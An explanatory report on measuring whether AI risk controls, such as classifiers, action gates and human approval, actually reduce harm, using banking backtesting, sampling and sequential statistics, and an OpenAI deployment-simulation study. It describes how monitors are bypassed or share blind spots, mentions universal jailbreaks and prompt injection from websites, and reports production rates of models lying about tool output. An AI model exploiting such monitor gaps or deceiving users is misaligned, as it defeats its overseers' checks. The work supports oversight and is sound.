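# Checking whether AI risk controls work: declared and observed residual risk

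## What residual risk is and what a blocking control's records can show

Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has taken measures to reduce it. Medical device makers, auditors and bank supervisors used the idea long before AI developers did. An AI system can cause damage, so its developer usually adds controls, such as a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) that refuses requests for weapon designs, a second model that inspects each command before it runs, or a person who must approve payments. None of these works every time. The developer releases the system with some statement about the remaining risk, and as people use the system, evidence accumulates about whether the statement was right.

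Medical engineering has the most settled vocabulary for risk. The international standard *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. ISO wrote the standard for device manufacturers but offers it as guidance for other products, and the terms apply to AI with little adjustment. A risk control measure makes a harm less likely or less severe. A blocking control, such as the weapons classifier, is a measure that stops a request, output or action before it takes effect, unlike a warning on the login page.

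Declared residual risk is the remaining risk as the party responsible for the system states it, in numbers or in words, before or at release. Observed residual risk is the remaining risk estimated from what happened in use or from independent tests of the running system. The two will almost never agree exactly, so a gap counts as a discrepancy when it is larger than chance and measurement error explain, which depends partly on sampling and confidence bounds. Both figures should also describe the same configuration, meaning the exact combination of model, prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards, because a safeguard that worked well with one model may work badly with its successor.

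### Installed, effective, and effective all year

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that has chosen a measure must check that the measure is in the product and that it works. Van Vroonhoven (2022) explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* that design verification can cover implementation and design validation can cover effectiveness. For a classifier that screens an AI agent's commands, checking implementation means confirming that commands pass through the classifier in the version customers run, at the threshold the designers chose. Checking effectiveness requires a set of dangerous commands and a count of how many the classifier stops. A company can have complete evidence of implementation without knowing that count.

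With the measure in place, the manufacturer estimates the risk again and compares it with criteria it set in advance. ISO requires objective criteria but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. If the risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer adds controls. If further control is impracticable, it may weigh the device's benefits against the remaining risk. If the benefits do not outweigh that risk, it has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it. After sale, the manufacturer must actively collect information from the field rather than wait for complaints, and must reopen the risk file when an estimated risk is no longer acceptable.

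Auditors assess separately whether a control is well designed, meaning that it would prevent or detect the failure if people operated it as described, and whether it operated effectively throughout a period. Accounting firms that examine cloud providers write two types of report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, often six to twelve months. Like a Type 1 report, a developer's test at release gives assurance about a single date. It would not detect an engineer later switching the classifier off for two weeks in February, or a new product sending its traffic by a route that avoids the classifier.

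### From a catch rate to an amount of harm

The figure that developers most often quote for a blocking control is its catch rate, the share of the dangerous events reaching it that it stops. One minus the catch rate is the miss rate, which statisticians call the false negative rate. A catch rate is not yet a residual risk. Getting from one to the other takes four more quantities:

expected harm = exposure × rate of dangerous events × (1 − coverage × catch rate) × severity

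Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred, such as the number of actions an agent performs in a month. The rate is the share of those occasions that are dangerous. Coverage is the share of relevant events that reach the control, and severity is the average damage from a dangerous event that gets through.

Suppose a coding agent performs 1,000,000 actions a month, and 1 in 10,000 would destroy data if nothing stopped it. That makes 100 dangerous actions a month. A classifier screens 90% of the agent's actions, because one older integration bypasses it, and it blocks 80% of the dangerous actions it screens. It therefore screens 90 dangerous actions and blocks 72. The 18 it misses and the 10 it doesn't screen add up to 28 that take effect. At an average loss of $5,000 each, the expected harm is $140,000 a month, compared with $500,000 without the classifier.

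The developer could truthfully declare a miss rate of 20%, because the classifier missed 18 of the 90 dangerous actions it checked. An auditor who counted destroyed databases could truthfully report that 28% of dangerous actions got through, because 28 of all 100 did, including 10 that bypassed the classifier. Even a perfect classifier would leave 10 losses a month until someone closed the bypass.

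Each factor requires a choice about how to define it. Van Vroonhoven lets a manufacturer choose the basis for stating the probability of harm, such as a single use, an hour of use, one device or a whole population. The same hazard can look rare or common depending on that basis. Van Vroonhoven also splits the probability in two: the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that the situation leads to harm. The formula above includes the second chance in severity, so a deleted table with a good backup counts as close to zero in the average. An average also suits frequent, moderate losses better than rare catastrophes, because one terrible event a century can have the same expected value as many small ones.

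The catch rate is the least stable factor when an adversary is involved. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework for governing AI agents from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, notes that guardrails which learned from past jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) may not recognise new ones. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on all or nearly all the prohibited requests in a test set. Against someone who has one, the catch rate is near zero, even if the average over older attacks is high.

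### Counting incidents before and after

A shorter method avoids most of these quantities. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026), which covers AI agents in finance and other regulated settings, calculates residual risk as (1 − κ) times the agent's intrinsic risk, where κ is the effectiveness of the controls on a scale from 0 to 1. Dixon estimates κ as one minus the ratio of incidents after the control to incidents before it. If a human approval process cuts unauthorized actions from 100 a year to 20, κ is 0.8 and a fifth of the intrinsic risk remains.

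This gives the right answer when conditions are steady. Incidents before the control equal exposure × rate, and incidents after it equal exposure × rate × (1 − coverage × catch rate). Exposure and rate cancel, so κ equals coverage × catch rate, or 0.72 for the coding agent. The method fails if the agent's use changed between the two years, if dangerous actions became more or less common for reasons unrelated to the control, or if people counted incidents less carefully in one year than in the other.

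Suppose unauthorized actions fell from 100 to 20 while the agent's workload fell from 1,000,000 actions to 100,000. The raw counts give an estimate of 0.8 for κ, even though incidents per action doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Conversely, if the workload grows fivefold and incidents stay at 100, the estimate is zero, even though incidents per action fell by 80%. Dividing each count by exposure, here the number of actions, corrects both errors.

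It does not correct for under-reporting. If 40 unauthorized actions occurred after the change and staff reported half of them, the estimate is 0.8 but the true value is 0.6. Reporting may fall when a control is introduced, because an employee who approved a bad action has little desire to report it, and an action that bypassed the approval step may also have bypassed the records.

Dixon presents the governance part of the paper as a preliminary attempt. Its extension to several kinds of risk gives each kind its own κ and a weight proportional to past losses, so a harm that has not happened yet would get a weight of zero. This is a weakness because many AI developers worry most about such harms.

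Many AI safeguards also ship with the model, so there is no earlier period without them to compare against. When a measure is always part of the design, Van Vroonhoven advises manufacturers to estimate the risk with it in place and discourages them from estimating a theoretical risk without it. That is sensible for a chatbot that has never run without its classifier, but evidence that the classifier works then has to come from something other than a comparison of two years.

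### What a log of blocks leaves out

The easiest record to get from a blocking control is the list of what it stopped. Suppose the coding agent's classifier also stops 1 in 1,000 of the harmless actions it screens, which is a false alarm rate, or false positive rate, of 0.1%. A month of the agent's actions then divides as follows.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 72 (caught) | 900 (false alarms) |
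| Allowed | 28 (missed or never screened) | 999,000 (rightly allowed) |

A log of blocks fills only the top row. The miss rate can't be calculated from it without a count of the dangerous actions that went through, and the false alarm rate can't be calculated without a count of the harmless ones. The log gives only a total of 972 blocks until someone reviews the entries and finds that 72, about 7%, were dangerous. Even a good classifier can produce a share this low, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so a tiny false alarm rate yields more entries than a high catch rate does.

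Now let the log grow to 990 entries the next month. At least three different changes would produce that number.

| What changed | Dangerous, blocked | Harmless, blocked | Entries in the log | Dangerous, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first month) | 72 | 900 | 972 | 28 |
| A quarter more dangerous actions | 90 | 900 | 990 | 35 |
| Classifier catches everything it screens | 90 | 900 | 990 | 10 |
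| More false alarms | 72 | 918 | 990 | 28 |

The log has the same length in all three cases, although losses rise by a quarter in one, fall by almost two thirds in another and stay the same in the third. Reviewing the entries would identify the false alarms but would not distinguish a worse month from a better classifier, since both give 90 dangerous blocks. A fall in blocks is also ambiguous, because attackers may have given up or may have found the older integration.

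The numbers in the bottom row have to come from other sources. Reviewers can check a sample of allowed actions, testers can plant dangerous actions and see which get through, and victims can report losses. Sampling is hard when dangerous actions are rare. In the example, 28 of the 999,028 allowed actions are dangerous, so a reviewer who drew 1,000 at random would find none of them 97 times out of 100.

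### Where organisations declare what remains

Some declarations stay inside the organisation, in a risk register, which lists the risks it has identified. Khoo and colleagues describe how a team would use one for an AI agent. The team scores each risk on two five-point scales, for impact (minimal to catastrophic) and likelihood (very rare to very likely), and risks above the organisation's threshold need controls. In their worked example, a hypothetical research assistant that searches the web, the risk that a malicious website feeds instructions to the agent gets 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. Of 38 applicable risks, 10 exceed the threshold, and the team has 17 controls to adopt or adapt. The example ends without scoring the risks again once the controls are running. Khoo and colleagues call it crucial to evaluate the residual risk and expect it to be significant even after several controls.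 But they consider it intrinsically difficult to identify because it depends so much on the particular system and how its capabilities interact.

Other declarations are public. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. The declaration in a system card is often a percentage, such as the share of attacks a classifier stopped. A risk report gives a longer argument that the danger from a model is acceptable, and may conclude with a phrase like "very low". Makers of medical devices must also tell users about significant residual risks. Van Vroonhoven distinguishes such disclosure from safety instructions, which are a control measure. For example, a notice that an agent sometimes deletes the wrong files discloses a residual risk, while advice to keep backups is meant to reduce it.

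Some of these forms are easier to check than others. Anyone with the test set and the system can repeat a test that gave 99%, though the result covers only one factor of the formula and leaves out exposure, coverage and the rate of attacks. A likelihood of 2 out of 5 can be checked if the organisation has written down what frequency a 2 stands for, including the unit, such as per year or per request. "Very low" is compatible with almost any count of incidents until its author states a count that would show it was wrong.

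### What companies and developers could demonstrate

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed whether companies commit to such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields like aviation and nuclear power. These frameworks are policies describing how the companies will keep catastrophic risks from advanced models within bounds. Among other things, the criteria say a company should name a measurable indicator of how well its safeguards work, set a threshold for it, and argue that meeting the threshold keeps residual risk below a stated tolerance.

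No company proved that its safeguards against misuse were sufficient, and the best score on that criterion was 25%. None set a measurable threshold for those safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, at 43%, on monitoring whether measures still work over time, while six companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic's text came closest to a check of declared against observed risk. For models under its third level of safeguards, Anthropic promised to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range, and to review performance at reasonable intervals.

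Stelling and colleagues scored only the framework documents, not system cards or internal practice, and some companies do measure their classifier's miss rate and publish it elsewhere. They also call their benchmark aspirational, and they used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The result still matters to people outside these companies because, at the time of the assessment, no framework contained a figure for misuse safeguards that outsiders could later check the company against.

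In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents for users. Each developer drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with its causes and preventive controls on one side and its consequences and protective controls on the other. The controls included narrow tool permissions, human approval and second models that check the agent's work. Some were weaker, and one developer who had used a disclaimer called it "a crappy solution".

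Lee and colleagues conclude that developers lacked methods to check after deployment whether the controls they had chosen reduced the risk. They don't report how many developers this applied to. Ten of the 35 struggled to assess risk in the first place, often because they lacked examples with a known right answer. A developer of a legal and compliance agent saw "almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect". Thirteen found that mature controls did not yet exist. All 35 worked for one company and described their own experience, which limits how well the numbers generalise. They had all worked on these risks before, at a firm with an AI ethics board and its own governance tools, so inexperience is a poor explanation for their difficulties.

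A larger group, 17 developers, worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many controls run on language models, and a model that checks an agent's command may pass it on one run and stop it on the next. One developer described this as "introducing another point of failure". One successful block is therefore little evidence that such a control works, and its effectiveness has to be measured as a rate over many trials.

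## Testing a declared rate against observed counts

Banks have compared declared rates with observed counts under a fixed rule since the late 1990s. Every trading day, a bank that uses its own risk model calculates its value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. It then backtests the model by comparing this figure with the day's actual result and counting any larger loss as an exception. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out how supervisors should respond to the number of exceptions. The Committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes international standards for bank capital.

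An accurate model produces an average of 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. Each quarter, supervisors count the exceptions of the previous twelve months and place the bank in a green, yellow or red zone. The zone sets the multiplier they apply to the bank's own risk measure to decide how much capital the bank must hold. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which took effect in January 2022, keeps the zone boundaries but renames the yellow zone amber and changes the multipliers.

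| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier now | Probability if the true rate is 1% | Probability if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
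| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The multipliers have halved because the Committee now applies them to a different measure of risk, but the relative penalty has hardly changed. Five exceptions raise the multiplier by 13% in both versions, and ten raise it by a third. The Committee chose these increases to bring a bank back to the standard it declared. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss exceeded on 2% of days, so raising the bank's figure by 14% would correct it.

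In the yellow zone, the multiplier rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for example by documenting the cause of each exception. The increase should apply if an exception came from a defect in the system, such as an overseas office reporting a position wrongly. An exception caused by unexpected market volatility that nearly all models would have failed to predict need not count against the bank. In the red zone, the increase is close to automatic, and the bank must start work on its model immediately.

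### How often the rule errs

A bank that exceeds its figure on 2% of days, twice the declared rate, stays green 44% of the time and reaches red only 3% of the time. An accurate bank lands in yellow or red 11% of the time through bad luck. A lower cutoff would catch more faulty models but also penalise more models that are sound. The Committee found no single cutoff that kept both errors low, so it created a middle zone where supervisors ask questions first. The rule detects large errors more reliably. A bank with a true rate of 5% stays green only 0.5% of the time.

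More observations would help. The Committee has supervisors derive the boundaries for other sample sizes from the same probabilities. Over 1,000 days, yellow would begin at 15 exceptions, and the bank with a true rate of 2% would stay green about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, during which the bank would keep using a faulty model. An AI control can screen a million actions in a month, so collecting observations is rarely difficult. Testing the control is difficult because few of the actions are dangerous and the operator doesn't know which ones.

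The rule also depends on the forecast and the results covering the same positions. Value-at-risk assumes that the positions a bank holds at the end of one day stay the same until the end of the next. Actual results include trades made during the day, which can cause exceptions unrelated to the model, and fee income, which can hide real exceptions. Banks must now run the test both on actual results and on the results they would have had with unchanged positions, and supervisors use whichever count of exceptions is higher. An AI developer can similarly test the configuration it released or count failures in the one its customers run, which may have new tools or a new prompt.

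### What a count can establish

The exact 95% binomial interval gives the range of true rates that are consistent with an observed count of failures. At its lower end, a count at least as high as the one observed would occur 2.5% of the time, and at its upper end, a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. Five exceptions in 250 days give an estimate of 2% and an interval of about 0.7% to 4.6%, which includes the declared 1% but also 4%.

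The cruder method of adding and subtracting two standard errors is unreliable for small counts, and with no failures it gives an interval from zero to zero. The exact method gives a useful upper bound even then. If testers run n independent trials without a failure, the highest rate they can't exclude with 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At a true rate of 3/n, n trials would produce no failures about 5% of the time.

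*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, lists how many trials without a failure are needed for common thresholds. A tester needs 29 to show that a rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A developer who reports no successful attacks in 300 attempts has given good evidence for a rate below 1% but very little for a rate below 0.1%.

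Srivastava has the team set the highest tolerable rate before the test, so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit the result. The claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound is at or below the threshold, as refuted if the evidence shows a violation, and as unresolved if there is too little evidence to decide. Under Srivastava's rules, an unresolved claim about a severe harm blocks deployment, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the yellow zone puts it on the bank. Srivastava, an independent researcher, states that nobody has validated the method empirically, but the bounds are standard statistics.

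### Repeated runs and shared causes

All these formulas assume independent trials. The Basel Committee names independence as the main assumption behind its test. AI testers often violate this assumption by running the same scenario several times. Suppose a team writes 30 attack scenarios, runs each of them 10 times and sees no failures. With 300 independent trials, the upper bound would be 1%. If the ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the team has only 30 independent trials and the bound is 10%.

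Most cases lie in between. Statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent trials, and the bound is 5.5%. A team that has seen no failures can't estimate ρ, because every run had the same result, so it is more cautious to report the bound for 30 trials, one per scenario. Repeated runs still show how consistently a control that relies on a language model behaves, but they provide no evidence about scenarios that nobody wrote.

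Failures in real use also share causes. The Basel Committee notes that after a sudden change in market conditions, an accurate model could produce many exceptions within weeks, all for the same reason. A supervisor might then just tell the bank to update its model quickly, though the Committee allows this only in extraordinary circumstances. Similarly, an attacker who controls one session of an AI agent might issue the same dangerous command 200 times, and if the control misses it every time, all 200 misses have one cause. They count as 200 when measuring damage but as one when measuring how often new attacks succeed.

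### Checking continuously

Most operators would rather watch a control all the time than test it once a year, but frequent checks produce more false alarms. If an analyst calculates a 95% interval every week and raises an alarm the first time the declared rate falls outside it, the chance of having raised a false alarm is at most 5% after the first week and grows with each further check.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks without this inflation. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The analyst compares the declared rate with an unacceptable rate, say 1% and 2%, and keeps a running score. Each exception adds 0.693, the logarithm of 2%/1%. Each clean day subtracts 0.010, the logarithm of 99%/98%. If the analyst accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction, the declaration fails when the score reaches 2.94 and passes when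 it reaches −2.94.

Five exceptions in the first 56 days would be enough to reject the declaration, and a bank with no exceptions would pass after 290 days. Deciding between exception rates of 1% and 2% takes about three years of trading days on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates would take more than six. An operator who can send 1,000 test attacks a day through an AI control could decide between the same two rates in a day or two.

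Wald's test assumes that the true rate stays constant. To detect when a control has become less effective, engineers use control charts, which factories adopted in the 1920s to monitor production. Suppose an operator sends 1,000 test attacks through a control every week, and it has so far missed 10% of them. The weekly miss rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. On the simplest chart, the operator investigates any week that is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means below 7.2% or above 12.8%. If the true miss rate rises to 11.5%, each week has only a 9% chance of triggering an investigation, so the operator takes about 11 weeks on average to notice the change.

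A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small excesses. Each week the operator takes the miss rate, subtracts 10.75% (halfway between the old rate and the worse one), and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative. If the operator investigates once the total passes 3.8 percentage points, the same change takes about six weeks to detect, and false alarms are rarer than on the simple chart. Neither chart would detect new kinds of attack that the weekly tests don't include.

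### Sampling the allowed events

The methods above need a count of failures. For a blocking control, the failures are among the allowed events, in the bottom row of the two-by-two table in the previous section. The most direct way to estimate the number of failures is to review a random sample of allowed events.

In an invented example, a gate (a control that checks each action of an AI agent before it runs) screens 1,000,000 actions in a month and blocks 4,500. Reviewers examine all the blocked actions and find that 3,600 were dangerous. The operator has declared a miss rate of 10%. If that is right, the 3,600 are 90% of all dangerous actions, so there were 4,000 in total and 400 got through.

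The reviewers then draw 3,000 of the 995,500 allowed actions at random and find 3 dangerous ones, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 996 of all the allowed actions are misses. The estimated miss rate is 996 / (3,600 + 996), or about 22%, more than twice the declared rate.

The exact confidence interval for 3 in 3,000 runs from 0.02% to 0.29%, which corresponds to about 205 to 2,900 misses and a miss rate between 5% and 45%. If the true miss rate were 10%, the reviewers would expect 1.2 dangerous actions in the sample and would find three or more about 12% of the time. This evidence does not refute the declaration, but a sample ten times larger with the same proportion of dangerous actions would.

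| | 3 found in 3,000 | 30 found in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated miss rate | 22% | 22% |
| 95% interval for the miss rate | 5% to 45% | 16% to 28% |
| Number expected if the declared 10% is right | 1.2 | 12 |
| Probability of finding at least this many if it is right | 12% | about 1 in 100,000 |

The operator could have known before starting that a sample of 3,000 actions might refute the declaration but could not support it. Even if the reviewers had found nothing dangerous, the 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of dangerous actions among those allowed, and so a miss rate of up to 22%. They would have needed a clean sample of about 7,500 to lower the bound on the miss rate to 10%. In Srivastava's terms, the first result leaves the claim unresolved.

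At one minute per action, reviewing 30,000 actions takes 500 hours. Risk-weighted sampling reduces the work by reviewing a larger share of the actions most likely to be dangerous and correcting the estimate for the uneven selection. Suppose the gate gives every action a risk score, and 95,500 of the allowed actions score in the middle range while 900,000 score low. The reviewers use 2,000 of their 3,000 reviews on the middle group and find 19 dangerous actions. That gives an estimate of about 900 misses in the group, with an interval of roughly 550 to 1,400, which is much narrower than before.

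They spend the other 1,000 reviews on the low group and find no dangerous actions. By the 3/n rule, this group could still contain up to 2,700, nearly three times the estimate for the middle group. An attack that completely fools the gate gets a low score, so the worst misses would be in the low group. A risk-weighted sample therefore also needs a large random part. An operator who reviews only suspicious events will learn mostly about near misses.

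### Planted cases and overlapping detectors

Testers can also plant dangerous actions and count how many the gate stops. They know how many they planted, so they don't have to search for the misses. If the gate misses 40 of 400 planted actions, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with an interval of about 7% to 13%. This takes far fewer reviews than the random sample needed.

The estimate applies only to the kind of action the testers planted, so the planted result of 10% and the sampled result of 22% can both be correct if real attackers use methods the testers didn't think of. Testers can check whether the gate recognises danger by sending cases straight to it, but they need to insert cases at the start of the system to find routes around the gate as well.

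Planted cases also help when a control has always been part of the system, because testers can run the same cases with it on and off. Srivastava gives a hypothetical result of 12 harms in 40 runs without the control and 1 in 80 with it. Dividing the observed rates suggests that the control cuts harm to about 4% of the rate without it. Srivastava instead divides the upper bound on the harm rate with the control by the lower bound on the rate without it, which gives 41%. The tests show that the control helps, but they are too small to show that it removes 96% of the harm.

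The same approach works for people who approve an agent's actions. Srivastava credits human oversight only after testers give reviewers deliberate errors at a realistic workload and record how many the reviewers notice and how often they interfere without reason. If the reviewer cannot stop or reverse the action, Srivastava treats the claim of oversight as refuted, whatever the detection rate.

The third way of estimating misses uses two independent detectors. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and checking what share of a later catch has marks. Suppose a separate team, working without access to the gate's decisions, finds 1,000 dangerous actions in the same month, and the gate had blocked 780 of them. The gate's catch rate is then about 78%. If the 3,600 dangerous actions it blocked are 78% of the total, there were about 4,600 and the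 gate missed about 1,000.

This method fails when the detectors have the same weaknesses. If both the team and the gate overlook commands written in an unusual encoding, those commands appear on neither list, so the overlap looks large and the estimate of misses is too low. Srivastava gives the limits on how often two controls can fail together when nobody has tested how their failures are related. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, they would fail together 2% of the time if they were independent, but the true figure can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. At 10%, the second control adds nothing, because it fails every time the first one does.

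Each method has a different weakness, so it helps to use more than one. Random samples reflect real use but need many reviews. Planted cases take little effort but are only as realistic as their authors made them. The overlap method needs two detectors that work differently. If planted tests show a 10% miss rate and the random sample shows 22%, the next step is to examine the sampled misses and add their types to the planted set.

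### Errors in the labels

The gate example assumed that the reviewers were always right about what was dangerous. In practice, the reviewer (or grader) is often a second language model, because people are too slow to read 30,000 actions. When dangerous actions are rare, even a small grader error rate can greatly change the count. At the declared miss rate of 10%, a sample of 30,000 actions would contain 12 dangerous ones. If the grader wrongly labelled just 0.06% of the harmless actions as dangerous, it would add 18 more, for a total of 30, the same count that seemed to refute the declared rate.

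A person can correct this error by rechecking the 30 labels in an afternoon. The opposite error is harder to find. A grader that recognises only 80% of dangerous actions would flag 30 when there were about 38, and the missed ones would be somewhere among the 29,970 actions it didn't flag. The operator can estimate the grader's miss rate by testing it on actions that experts have already classified.

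Labels on the blocked actions also affect the result. If an expert with a stricter definition of "dangerous" labeled 3,000 of the 4,500 blocked actions dangerous instead of 3,600, the gate's estimated miss rate would rise from 22% to 25%, even though it had allowed the same actions. If the grader and the gate run on the same underlying model, the grader is likely to approve the dangerous actions that the gate wrongly allowed, for the same reason. Before accepting a low miss rate, an auditor should ask what the grader was and who checked it.

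### United States guidance on bank models

Banks have long used backtesting, but US bank supervisors don't require anything similar for AI agents. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk.

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, and mentions backtesting as one way to do so. If deviations persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. But a footnote describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and places them outside the guidance. For these systems, the agencies say only that a bank's own risk management and governance practices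 should determine the appropriate controls.

The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It therefore applies to a conventional fraud classifier but not to a language model that decides whether an agent's payment may proceed. Even for the models it covers, the agencies will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

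The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, reported that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported, citing sources, that by October all three agencies were asking banks about the limits on their AI agents, how the banks monitored and approved the agents' actions, and how they could shut the agents down.

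On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework that its examiners may use for systems that the April guidance left out. One of its six pillars, assurance, concerns evidence that the controls on an AI system or agent continue to work. The framework suggests stronger controls and more independent validation where the consequences of failure are greater. A simple agent that can start payments might therefore need more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

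The framework adds no requirements, as the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the framework's language as largely permissive, with lists of what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. An examiner can ask a bank how it knows that an agent's controls still work. But neither the April guidance nor the framework raises a bank's capital requirement once failures reach a certain number, as the Basel rule does for trading losses.

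## OpenAI's release forecasts compared with production rates

Supervisors can backtest value-at-risk because they can compare a bank's forecast with the next day's result. Developers' safety tests seldom produce a forecast that can be checked this way. OpenAI, for example, tests each new model on "challenging prompts", real conversations that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, produced disallowed harassment in 21% of them, compared with about 0.06% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on challenging prompts do not represent average use.

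Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how a team at OpenAI forecasts the rate in ordinary use before release and checks it afterwards. They call the method Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and deletes the rest.
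2. The candidate model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close to the live product as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the grader's prompt for each. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

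Step 4 produces a declared rate, and step 5 produces an observed rate. Because the candidate model writes only one reply per conversation, the simulation can't capture how users adapt to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The data come from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All four are Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer. The graders run on GPT-5 Thinking and cover 20 categories. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output, and for these the graders also read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in each category give 60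 comparisons.

### Predictions and scoring rules

The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts and statistical tests in early March 2026, around the time of release. On 20 April it registered new forecasts from a more realistic version of the simulation. The outcomes came from conversations between 12 and 26 March, and the team did not look at them until 21 April. It therefore made the forecasts in the main analysis without seeing the results, but six weeks after the release.

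Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses. First, they expected the simulation to forecast better than a baseline that keeps every rate the same as the previous model's. Second, they expected it to beat a baseline built from challenging prompts, which converts test scores into production rates using a line fitted to the results of three earlier models. Third, they expected no new kind of misaligned behaviour to occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

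The team measures the size of an error with the symmetric multiplicative error, the larger of forecast ÷ observed and observed ÷ forecast. If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. This error is undefined when either rate is zero, so the team applies Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate from K flagged replies among N as (K + ½) / (N + 1). With no flagged replies in 200,000, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000.

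The formal tests use a different score, the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the forecast p made the observed count:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, and common categories influence it far more than rare ones. The GPT-5.4 forecast was wrong by a factor of 3.5 for extremism and 2.5 for fabricated facts, but the error for fabricated facts worsened the score about 40 times as much because they were 70 times as common.

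### Results for GPT-5.4

Across the 60 comparisons, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This mainly shows that the simulation can be used to distinguish common misbehaviour from rare. A selection of the GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues shows that errors for single categories varied widely. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error if assuming no change |
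|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
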